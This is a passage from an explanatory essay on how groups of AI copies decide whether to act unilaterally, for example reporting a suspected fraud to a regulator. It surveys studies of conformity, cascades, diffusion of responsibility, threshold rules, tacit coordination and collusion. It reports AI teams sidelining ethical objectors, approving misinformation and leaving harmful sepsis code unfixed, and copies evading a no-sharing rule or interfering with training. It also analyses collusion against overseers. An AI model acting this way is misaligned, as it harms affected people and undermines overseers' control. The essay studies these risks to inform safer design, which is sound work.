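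In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 hidden-profile tasks and gave them to groups of copies of 15 models. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an evacuation. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels and lies across a bridge. One agent alone knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another alone knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

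After discussion, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best group, all copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. Li and colleagues deliberately kept tasks in which partial information misleads, so these rates don't describe ordinary work, and the models date from 2025. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse than people who had all the facts, choosing correctly 39% of the time after discussion compared with 60%.

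The agents failed mainly because they didn't mention what they knew. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in the first round, the accuracy of groups of GPT-4.1 copies rose from 4% to 93% on a subset of 18 tasks. Just telling agents to share everything helped much less, raising accuracy to 47% in a separate test on three tasks. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which improved accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than one point with seven.

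A short protocol worked nearly as well as forced disclosure. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each summarised the best evidence and remaining doubts before voting. On the same 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 80% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the three copies at the drug company would probably do better to exchange documents in a fixed format than to chat freely about whether to write to the regulator.

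### Debates over the same evidence

In most experiments on AI debate, every agent sees the same question, so the agents have no separate facts to combine. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small open-weight model answer questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. One condition used the majority answer. In others, the copies read one another's answers and revised their own for several rounds before the vote. The figures below are average accuracies for debates in which every copy saw all the others' answers.

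| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72% | 62% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 77% | 72% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 74% | 69% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70% | 68% |

On average, voting alone did better than debate, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. Debate did slightly better than voting on some benchmarks, such as those for common sense and professional medicine with the Qwen model.

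Choi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. In their model, each copy's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A copy answers at random in proportion to its counts, and after each round it adds one count for every answer it hears. Suppose all five copies start with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. On average a copy will hear three right answers and two wrong ones, counting its own. Its expected counts become six and four, and its chance of being right is still 60%. In symbols, if p_t is a copy's belief in the right answer after round t, then

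E[p_t | beliefs at round t − 1] = p_(t−1).

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. An individual debate can move towards the truth or away from it, but the average doesn't change.

The theorem also suggests why debate can do worse than a vote. If five copies are each right 60% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If a debate first brings all five to the same answer without making any of them more accurate, the majority is right only 60% of the time. This debate removes the independence that made the vote useful, and copies of one model have little of it to begin with.

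In this model, however, copies learn only one another's answers. A copy that receives a new document can do more than add one to a count of answers, so the theorem doesn't rule out the gain in the three-document example.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the votes of three-agent groups before and after two rounds of debate. The groups used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, alone and in mixtures, and answered samples of 100 questions from three question sets. On common-sense questions, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups. The worst result was on general-knowledge questions, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. Some groups improved, including a mixture of all three models that rose from 58% to 63% on the same general-knowledge questions.

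The groups of a single model are more relevant to copies. Three copies of Llama lost three to five percentage points on every question set. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, changed by at most one point in either direction. Debate may therefore do less harm among more capable copies, but it did not noticeably help them.

Across the groups, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not make the harmful changes significantly less frequent.

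### Conformity and cascades

An agent can have a good reason to follow the others, since their answers are evidence. But if everyone does so, the group may lose most of its information, in what economists call an information cascade. Suppose copies announce their verdicts one after another, fraud and innocence start out equally likely, and each copy's private evidence is right 70% of the time. If the first two verdicts agree, the third copy should follow them even when its own evidence disagrees, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later copy is in the same position, so the verdicts reflect only the first two copies' evidence.

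If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the process starts again. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 16%,

however many copies take part. A secret vote of five independent copies would be wrong about as often, and a secret vote of 500 almost never. Five hundred copies speaking in turn could thus be no more reliable than five voting separately.

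Real models, which are not perfectly rational, sometimes give way to a majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the unanimous wrong answer of seven supposed peers. The models abandoned their own judgment for that answer in 13.3% of trials. When the researchers described the peers as fellow AI assistants in a study that also included humans, the rate rose to 17.4%. Labelling the peers as members of the model's own family had a similar average effect, though it was not statistically significant. People conformed more in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, accepting an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line 32% of the time.

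In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity to 5.5%. Among the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. That is a bad sign for discussion among copies, because the only dissenter may be the copy that has read the lawyer's memo. Written reasoning helped more, cutting conformity to a majority with no group label from 13.3% to 6.7%. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's judgment before it sees anyone else's, which would also prevent a cascade in the first round.

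Developers could train copies to be more stubborn, but the copies would then learn less from their peers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures how often models keep a right answer when their peers are wrong, and how often they accept a right answer from peers when their own is wrong. Remedies that raise one rate lower the other. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, suggest that a model should check its peers' answers against the evidence rather than count them as votes. A copy can do this when a peer cites a document, but hardly when a peer says only "I would report it".

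Groups of copies can also develop preferences that none of the copies has alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired copies at random within groups of 24. Each copy chose a letter, gained points if its partner chose the same one, and had a memory of its last five rounds. Whole groups settled on a single letter, although no copy was told that it belonged to a group.

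Copies of Llama 3.1-70B choosing between Q and M began with no significant preference, picking M 51% of the time. By their third round they picked it 56% of the time, because they responded differently to equivalent histories of Qs and Ms. Further rounds reinforced this preference, which testing the copies one at a time would not have revealed.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the other letter. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. However, the agents' only aim was to match, and neither letter was better. A decision about the regulator has better and worse answers, so evidence should make copies harder to convert. The risk is greater if the copies come to value agreement for its own sake, or if a forger can supply a few participants that never change their minds.

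### From wrong answers to objections

Apart from the letter game, these experiments measure accuracy on questions with known answers. None of them has copies decide whether to disobey. Their results probably apply to the factual part of such a decision, such as whether the trial data are genuine. They are weaker evidence about whether a copy will object once it believes something is wrong, because that also depends on what the copy thinks its job is and on how others respond.

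*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. The researchers compared single agents with teams on ten consulting assignments and two programming tasks, all of which involved a conflict between business success and ethics. In one consulting assignment, based on a real case of discriminatory lending, the client was a bank that wanted higher profits. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' consulting proposals scored 2.9 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale than those of single agents. Most of the gap remained after the researchers removed the cases in which an agent refused the assignment.

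Some agents in the teams refused or raised ethical concerns by email. The others ignored them, stopped writing to them and finished the proposal without them. The teams avoided the spoiler version of the curse, but they did so without considering whether the objector was right. In a programming task, one agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation in a news feed. The second agent approved it without comment, although it had built a more balanced method itself.

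The gap depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting assignments and one of the two programming tasks, but not on the other. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's models.

### Diffusion of responsibility

A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), looked for the cause. It asked five Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. In the test data, 28 of 100 patients have sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that meets the first goal, costs at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the models could not meet both goals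 and had to choose between safety and savings.

The experiment compared a single agent doing a whole job with a team of nine copies of the same model. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. When the task was to write a program that detects sepsis, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender without too much misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on another task, was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a team on a given task.

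Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to how the teams worked, but none reliably closed the gap. They added a group chat for all nine agents. They required approval for each piece of work from dedicated reviewers, the other coders or the manager, and sometimes told these approvers to look for safety problems in the whole system. They also made every coder responsible for safety, or required coders to take concerns to the manager.

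Two other measures worked better, especially together. In one, the manager appointed a coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program and was allowed to change anyone's files. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and gave it to all the coders before they started. The figures below show how many percentage points each measure added to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an unaided team. The last column shows how much better a single agent did than that team.

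| Model | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety specification | Lead and specification | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +54 | +79 | +54 | +84 | +60 |
| Opus 4.7 | +16 | +23 | +16 | +29 | +36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | +38 | +7 | +36 | +35 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | +16 | +5 | +19 | +1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +6 | −1 | +11 | +11 | +5 |

Group chat helped Mythos Preview a lot but did not help Opus 4.6. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real records, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. In unaided teams, at least one agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of runs. Teams also tested less than single agents did, and when they found harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents said the problem was another agent's responsibility, while others argued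 that it did not need fixing.

Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the classic studies of bystanders, people were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed others were present. Among copies, it arises partly because developers train models to stay within their instructions, so a copy assigned to write one module may reasonably leave the rest alone.

Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points. The same behaviours explained about three quarters of the benefit of a safety lead and a similar share of the smaller benefit of group chat, but almost none of the benefit of the specification. The specification apparently made each coder more cautious in its own part, which may be why the two measures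 work best together.

The agents were not randomly assigned to test or not, so these figures do not prove that the behaviours caused the difference. On the news recommender, the behaviours explained only 16% of the gap. A safety lead alone barely helped there, but a lead and a specification together closed much of the gap. The study also covers only Claude models. One of its tasks is closer to objecting, and uses the same kind of consulting assignments as Shen and colleagues. For Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a specification raised it further.

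Diffusion of responsibility works against the unilateralist's curse. The mathematics of the curse assumes that a copy is as likely to act in a group as alone. Suppose a lone copy has a 16% chance of wrongly writing to the regulator, but each of five copies has only a 3% chance because it leaves the matter to the others. The chance that at least one of the five writes is 14%, slightly lower than for the lone copy. But the same reluctance would also hold back justified reports, and a vote or discussion cannot correct this if no copy raises the question.

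A group with a safety lead defers to one chosen member. If only the lead may act, the group wrongly reports no more often than a single copy would, though a majority vote among fairly independent copies would do better. A lead who collects the others' documents before deciding could gain much of the benefit of discussion without needing everyone to agree.

The leads in these experiments were acting within their orders when they rewrote another coder's work, because the instructions included a safety goal and the manager had given them the authority to pursue it. A copy that appointed itself safety lead and wrote to the regulator would have no such authority, even if every other copy agreed with it.

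## Can copies avoid the curse without communicating?

Copies can weaken the curse without communicating if each demands stronger evidence before acting. This works well when they know roughly how many copies there are and their errors are independent, and much less well otherwise. It also relies on the copies behaving alike, and the same similarity may let them misbehave together.

### Acting only on stronger evidence

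Careful bidders at an auction bid less than they think the goods are worth, which economists call bid shading. A bid matters only if it wins, and it wins only if everyone else bid less, so a bidder should ask what the goods are probably worth in that case. Bostrom and colleagues use the same reasoning to propose that agents adjust their own estimates. An agent's choice to act makes a difference only when nobody else acts, so it should judge the action as if its estimate were the highest.

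They calculate how favourable the estimate needs to be in a simple case. The true value V* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each agent's estimate adds independent normal noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. All N agents know this, know N, and act only if their estimate is above the same threshold T. The best threshold is the one that maximises the group's expected payoff,

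E[V* · (1 − F(T − V*)^N)],

where F is again the cumulative distribution function of the errors. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents the threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1.

For four agents and a harmful step with V* = −1, this threshold cuts the chance that someone acts from 50% to 9%. A good step with V* = +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. For the five copies at the drug company, the threshold would be about 1.1. Their highest estimate was +0.4, so none of them would write to the regulator.

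The threshold is close to the average size of the highest of N errors, so as N grows it rises quickly at first and then slowly. For a thousand copies it is about 3.2. If all thousand kept to it, the chance that any of them took the step when V* = −1 would be about 1%, compared with nearly 100% without the adjustment.

### Predicting how the others would vote

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that agents who cannot hold a vote should act only if they judge that a majority of those able to act would approve. If everyone predicts accurately, the result matches that of a real vote. If agents overestimate how many others share their view, the rule can still restrain the most optimistic ones, provided they realise they are unusually optimistic.

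A copy may not realise that it is in the minority. With the same prior as before, the copy with the estimate of +0.4 would put the chance that the step is good at 61%, based on its own estimate alone, and would think each of the other copies more likely than not to approve. It would therefore predict a majority in favour and send the email, although the other four estimates are all below zero. In this model, every agent with a favourable estimate makes the same prediction, so the rule changes nothing until the agent learns something about the others.

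A copy might learn something from the other copies' silence. If hundreds of copies have opened the trial data over three months and none has reported it, most of them probably saw no good reason to. But their silence is weaker evidence of that if they were also following a cautious rule.

Having the same weights should help copies predict one another, but a copy that asks what it would do in another's place may just repeat its own opinion. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had instances of one model choose targets, such as coloured balls, without communicating. The instances predicted each other's choices with more than 90% accuracy when they had to choose the same target, but with only about 30% accuracy when they had to choose different ones. A copy that has read a damning spreadsheet would probably predict the vote better by asking what it would have concluded without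 the spreadsheet.

Even an accurate prediction can lead to the wrong decision. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported publication. For the drug company's copies, that could mean guessing what the patients in the trial would want.

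### Would one copy gain by making an exception?

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if all the agents follow the best shared rule, none can improve the expected result by breaking it. This applies even when the rule is cautious and one copy thinks it can safely act on its own judgment because the other 499 are holding back.

The theorem concerns n agents who value every outcome identically, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. A strategy assigns to each possible observation a probability of doing nothing. Because the agents are identical, they all arrive at the same strategy. Suppose this strategy is at least a local optimum, so that no small change made by all of them at once would improve the expected result. Armstrong shows that the agents are then in a Nash equilibrium, meaning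 that no agent can improve the expected result by changing only its own strategy, however large the change.

The proof uses the linearity of expected utility and the symmetry of the agents. Let fᵢ(oᵢ) be the probability that agent i does nothing after observing oᵢ. The chance that nobody acts is

f₁(o₁) × f₂(o₂) × … × fₙ(oₙ).

Each agent's probability appears once in this product, so if the others keep their strategies fixed, the group's expected utility is linear in the remaining agent's strategy. Moving a tenth of the way towards a new strategy brings a tenth of the gain. Because the agents are identical, a given change has the same effect whichever of them makes it.

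Now suppose one agent could gain by switching to another strategy. It would also gain by moving slightly toward that strategy, and so would any other agent that made the same move. If they all moved together, the gains would add up, and for a small enough move the interactions between their moves would be too small to matter. The shared strategy would therefore not be a local optimum, which contradicts the assumption.

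So the 500th copy should not treat its evidence as a reason to break the rule, because the rule already covers what to do with evidence of that strength. But the theorem does not guarantee that the rule is good, because a local optimum can be much worse than the best available strategy.

Armstrong adds as a corollary that if the best shared strategy tells agents to act with a probability between 0 and 1 after some observations, a single agent can change all of its own such probabilities without making the expected result better or worse.

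*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem to any game in which all players receive the same payoff. In one example, two identical self-driving taxis each choose whether to pick up passengers going home or passengers going to work. The payoff is 2 if they choose differently and 1 if they choose the same. The best shared strategy is for each to toss a coin, which gives 1.5 on average, and neither taxi can raise that average by changing only its own strategy.

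If one taxi always drove people home and the other always drove them to work, the payoff would be 2 every time. Armstrong had noted that giving agents different roles could do better than any shared strategy. Emmons and colleagues add that the coin-tossing solution is unstable, because if one taxi begins to favour home even slightly, the other should always choose work. In randomly generated games with two to five players, they found this instability in 36% to 60% of the best shared strategies, depending on the size of the game.

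### How well can silent copies do?

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* examines a case in which the best shared strategy does involve chance. A step is equally likely to be good or harmful, and taking a harmful step is as bad as failing to take a good one. Each agent has only a private impression, favourable or unfavourable, which is right with some fixed probability. In one example, there are 15 agents whose impressions are right 75% of the time.

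Suppose the other 14 would all act on a favourable impression. An agent with a favourable impression makes a difference only if none of them acts, which means all 14 have unfavourable impressions. The odds that the step is good are then 3 × (1/3)^14, or about 1 to 1.6 million, so the agent should hold back. But if all 15 reason this way, they all hold back regardless of their impressions. The agent can then learn nothing from the others' inaction, so it should act after all.

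The way out of this loop is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. Let s be the probability of acting. Agents are indifferent between acting and holding back when

0.75 × (1 − 0.75s)^14 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25s)^14,

which gives s of about 15%. The figures below compare this rule with three others.

| How the 15 copies decide | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step does not happen |
|---|---|---|
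| Each acts on its own impression | 99% | nearly 0% |
| Each acts on a favourable impression 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| One copy, chosen in advance, decides | 25% | 25% |
| All vote and the majority decides | 2% | 2% |

Rational restraint removes most of the bias towards acting, but the group is still wrong 30% of the time on average, more often than a single copy. Adding copies hardly changes this. The two error rates settle at about 42% and 19%, whereas those of a majority vote fall towards zero. The post concludes that rational agents still do far better if they vote, but its comparison assumes that errors are independent, which is not true of copies of one model.

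The threshold rule did much better than this because it allowed for strong evidence. Under normal noise, an estimate of 3.3 is much stronger evidence than an estimate of 0.3, so each of a thousand copies can hold back unless it gets one of the rare estimates high enough to justify acting. Bare favourable impressions are all equally strong, so copies that have nothing else to go on can only hold back at random. Real evidence of fraud varies in strength, so the threshold rule is the better model of the drug company if the copies can judge how strong their own evidence is.

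Choosing one copy in advance to decide works better than random restraint, and it needs no messages if every copy knows which one was chosen. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting only the tallest person able to act decide. For AI copies, the rule could be that only the session with the lowest number decides, but that copy may never open the trial data.

Giving copies different labels may not be enough to divide the work between them. Yuan and colleagues gave two instances of one model the public roles "Leader" and "Follower" and had them collect eight balls in ten steps. They made no progress in any step where both chose the same ball. With random sampling switched off, they never finished, because they kept choosing the same ball and changed their choices in the same way after each collision. In a larger set of tests, instances succeeded 71.1% of the time when they tried to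 predict each other and 99.6% of the time when they used the shared scene to work out which part of the job belonged to each role.

### Building caution into every copy

An AI developer can set a threshold for all copies by training them to treat each decision as a policy. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) encourages a related habit by asking Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". If all 1,000 ask which household chemicals form a dangerous gas, most are probably curious or worried about safety, and a basic answer does little harm. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer.

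The thousand users are separate cases, so the exercise addresses the volume of decisions and not directly the curse. To address the curse, a copy at the drug company would need to imagine 500 copies reading the same file, any of which could send the email. Anthropic also asks Claude to hold unrequested actions to a higher standard than instructed ones, which should raise the threshold for sending a regulator an unrequested email.

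The amount of extra caution should depend on what happens after the copy acts. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that institutions often correct for overconfident individuals. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He thinks individual caution matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. By the same reasoning, a copy should need stronger evidence to publish the trial data online than to send it to a regulator, who will investigate before punishing anyone.

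Emmons and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to agents trained with shared weights. If training reaches a local optimum for the whole group, retraining one copy alone cannot improve the result. This holds only if training rewards the copies for their joint result. A copy rewarded only for its own session has no reason to account for the other 499.

Telling copies about one another may not be enough to avoid the curse. In some trials of a simple game, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) told models that the other player was an identical copy. The models discussed the other player's identity more in their written reasoning, but their choices barely changed. The game did not involve disobedience, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so training aimed at restraint could work better.

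Choosing a threshold also requires a value for N, and a copy rarely knows how many others have read or will read the same file. If a thousand copies each used the threshold meant for four, at least one would almost certainly take the step with V* = −1. Four copies would take a good step with V* = +1 only 5% of the time if they used the threshold meant for a thousand. The developer can estimate N better than a copy can, but N varies between deployments.

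A threshold also works less well when copies share errors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents built on a few similar models will have the same biases and ways of failing. Suppose half the variance in a thousand copies' errors is common to all of them. The threshold of 3.2, which assumes independent errors, is then too strict, and the copies take a good step with V* = +1 only about 55% of the time. Lowering the threshold to about 2.3 corrects this, but the copies then take a harmful step with V* = −1 about 9% of the time, because a threshold cannot remove an error that they all make together.

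### Coordination without messages

People who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Two people who have to meet in Paris but cannot discuss where might both go to the Eiffel Tower. The economist Thomas Schelling described such choices in 1960, and they are now known as focal points or Schelling points. Agents that match their actions this way are coordinating tacitly.

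Ballestero and colleagues measured how well language models do this. They gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended prompts, such as naming a city or a number. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen player's answer or differ from it. The figures below show how often two copies of the same model, or two people, gave the same answer.

| Task | Copies of one model | Humans |
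|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the other player | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from the other player | 27% | 4% |

The copies already agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to, so much of their agreement involved no strategy. But they could also aim for agreement. The models picked the number 1 about 6% of the time when any number would do, and 79% of the time when they were trying to match.

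Tacit coordination has limits. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people who had answered similar questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as the Amsterdam group but clearly worse than the Nottingham group, especially where the obvious answer depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated better with one another than mixed groups did. More reasoning did not help, and one model sometimes reasoned at length and then picked the first option on a randomly ordered list.

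Until recently, coordinating on longer tasks seemed harder. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) found that frontier models struggled to coordinate with unfamiliar partners even in very simple games, largely because they reasoned poorly about what their partners believed.

Newer models have done better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs to play cooperative games and improved them by having each program play with itself. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs, which had had no contact. In one layout of a cooking game, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 200 with partners from their own run and an average of 196 with partners from other runs. The best earlier method's score fell from 170 to 112. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together, and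 more capable models generally wrote better programs. Greater capability may not explain the whole improvement, because these models, unlike Hayler and colleagues' agents, had time to test and revise their programs.

All these games were harmless, and the players were told to cooperate. But the games show an ability that copies could also use against their overseers. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) found that copies of several models converged on ways to share information despite a rule against it, and did so more in larger groups.

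Without communicating, copies can probably coordinate on restraint more easily than on most misconduct, because each copy only has to do nothing. A plan that gives copies different roles would be harder, since they often failed to act differently from one another when they tried. But some misconduct needs no plan. For example, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always interfered with the training run, although they had no contact with one another. If one copy writes a program with a hidden flaw and another reviews it, the reviewer may let the flaw through for the same reason that the first copy put it there.

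Closing the channel between copies stops them from sharing documents or agreeing on a plan in words, but they are still not independent, because they have the same weights and often much of the same input. Overseers can reduce the similarity by mixing models or making the sampling more random, both of which lowered agreement in Ballestero and colleagues' experiments. But mixing models brings back part of the original problem. If each developer has trained in a different threshold for acting, the model with the lowest threshold is the most likely to act, however cautious the others are.

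## When does a channel for restraint become a channel for collusion?

Copies that can reliably stop one copy from acting can usually also act together against their overseers, because both take much the same abilities. A channel for restraint becomes a channel for collusion when the copies use it to hide things from their overseers or to get around the overseers' decisions. Conferring may therefore prevent many small mistakes and still do more harm than good, if the few mistakes that remain are much larger.

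### Coordination and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "AI collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In economics and law, collusion generally means secretive cooperation that harms others, as when rival firms agree to keep prices high. For copies of an AI, the others are their overseers, so collusion here means coordination among AI agents that works against them.

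Three copies at the drug company are coordinating when they show one another their documents, and they are colluding if they agree to tell the company that they found nothing suspicious. The case is harder if the company really did fake the data and the copies vote to write to the regulator. Patients benefit, but the copies are still colluding because they are working together against their overseer. Unless the overseers have agreed in advance to let the copies deviate in such cases, every vote to deviate is a joint decision against them.

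Collusion can arise without a plan or communication. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that set prices automatically. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites evidence from Assad and colleagues (2020) that this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, apparently because the algorithms learned to keep prices high. The stations were rivals, and each could have gained customers by cutting its prices. Copies of one model may have no such competing interests, which could make collusion easier.

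### The same tools for both

To restrain a member, copies in a group must be able to recognise one another, share evidence, decide by some rule, and hold members to the decision. The same four abilities help a group that wants to act against its overseers.

| Ability | Use in stopping a mistaken email to the regulator | Use against the overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising one another | Counting only the votes of real copies | Keeping overseers and their test accounts out |
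| Sharing evidence | Comparing the trial documents | Comparing what the overseers know and which logs they read |
| A decision rule | Settling whether to report | Settling on a plan or a common story |
| A hold over members | Blocking the copy that would send the email anyway | Blocking the copy that would warn the overseers |

How tightly the channel binds its members matters most, because a copy acting alone can also expose collusion. Suppose 500 copies are all hiding something from the company, and each has a 1% chance of deciding to tell. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99%. If they make a single shared judgment 60% of the time, as in one version of the five-copy calculation, and otherwise decide independently, the chance is still 40%. But if they vote on whether to tell and the result binds everyone, the chance falls to 0.6%, because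 a binding vote stops a lone honest copy from telling as effectively as it stops a lone overconfident copy from acting.

The overseers could exempt messages to themselves from the vote, so that copies need the group's approval to write to outsiders but not to warn the company. This would help a good deal where the overseers are honest, but at the drug company, the person who receives the warning may be the one who faked the data.

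Even a group that can only tell its members to hold back may be unsafe, because holding back includes keeping quiet about another copy's misconduct, and that silence may be enough for collusion.

### Fewer mistakes, but larger ones

In the five-copy calculation, with each copy wrong 10% of the time and a 60% chance of a shared judgment, a vote cuts the chance of a wrongful act from 22.4% to 6.3%. Suppose a wrongful act by uncoordinated copies does 1 unit of harm, and one that the group has agreed on does H units. The expected harm is then 0.224 without a vote and 0.063 × H with one. The vote makes things worse on average if

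H > 0.224 / 0.063 ≈ 3.5.

A joint mistake could easily be 3.5 times as bad as one copy's mistake. If one copy wrongly accuses the company, the company can point to the 499 that did not, whereas if the copies vote to accuse it, they might all back the accusation, lock the trial files and refuse to do any more work. But if a "yes" vote only allows one copy to send one email, H is close to 1 and the vote is a clear improvement.

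The break-even value of H depends heavily on how often the copies share a judgment. Each copy's error rate is fixed at 10% in the figures below.

| Chance of a shared judgment | Break-even H, 5 copies | Break-even H, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | practically unlimited |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The more alike the copies are, the less extra harm it takes to cancel the benefit of a vote. This break-even level of harm is in most cases higher for a thousand copies than for five, but a thousand copies acting together would probably also do more damage.

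The calculation assumes that every wrongful majority leads to joint action. If a wrongful majority does so only with probability q, and otherwise leads to a single ordinary mistake, the break-even value for five copies rises to about 1 + 2.5/q. With q at 10%, a joint mistake would have to be 26 times as bad as a lone one. The calculation also assumes that the losing side obeys the vote, that five copies sending the same mistaken email do no more harm than one, and that justified acts can be ignored.

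The calculation's most important assumption is that the copies want what their overseers want and go wrong only by misjudging the facts. If they share an aim that the overseers would reject, a majority against the overseers is no longer an accident with a 6.3% chance of happening. The vote prevents about 0.16 units of harm per decision. Opening the channel would cancel that benefit if it also created a chance of about 1 in 6,200 per decision of a disaster causing 1,000 units of harm. Nobody can currently estimate such a small probability for a real model, so the decision to open the channel depends heavily on more general arguments about whether AI systems would collude.

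### Would a group of AIs collude?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), he proposes using AI systems without trusting any one of them. Some would propose plans, others would look for flaws in them, and others would monitor the work and report to humans. This would be useless if the systems covered for one another, so he lists six conditions that make collusion difficult. The table below applies his list to copies of one model.

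| Condition that hinders collusion | Copies working separately | Copies that confer |
|---|---|---|
| There are many actors | Often met | Often met |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Met if overseers act on a single warning | Weaker if the group can silence members |
| The actors have different histories and objectives | Mostly not met | Mostly not met |
| Communication is limited | Met | Not met |
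| Each decision is made once, and others can observe little of it | Met if copies keep no memory | Not met if they confer repeatedly |
| The actors do not share knowledge of their situation | Partly met | Not met |

Drexler argues that these conditions require little sacrifice because they are good engineering practice anyway. For example, several different critics find more flaws than one, and a fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives more stable results.

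The usual objection is that twenty systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate, possibly one the designers had not thought of, if they could all do better that way than by betraying one another. Each system would only have to prefer its share of the gains to what it would get by obeying, even if the systems didn't like one another or have the same aims. They might also predict one another's reasoning far better than any human could, which would make promises between them easier to trust.

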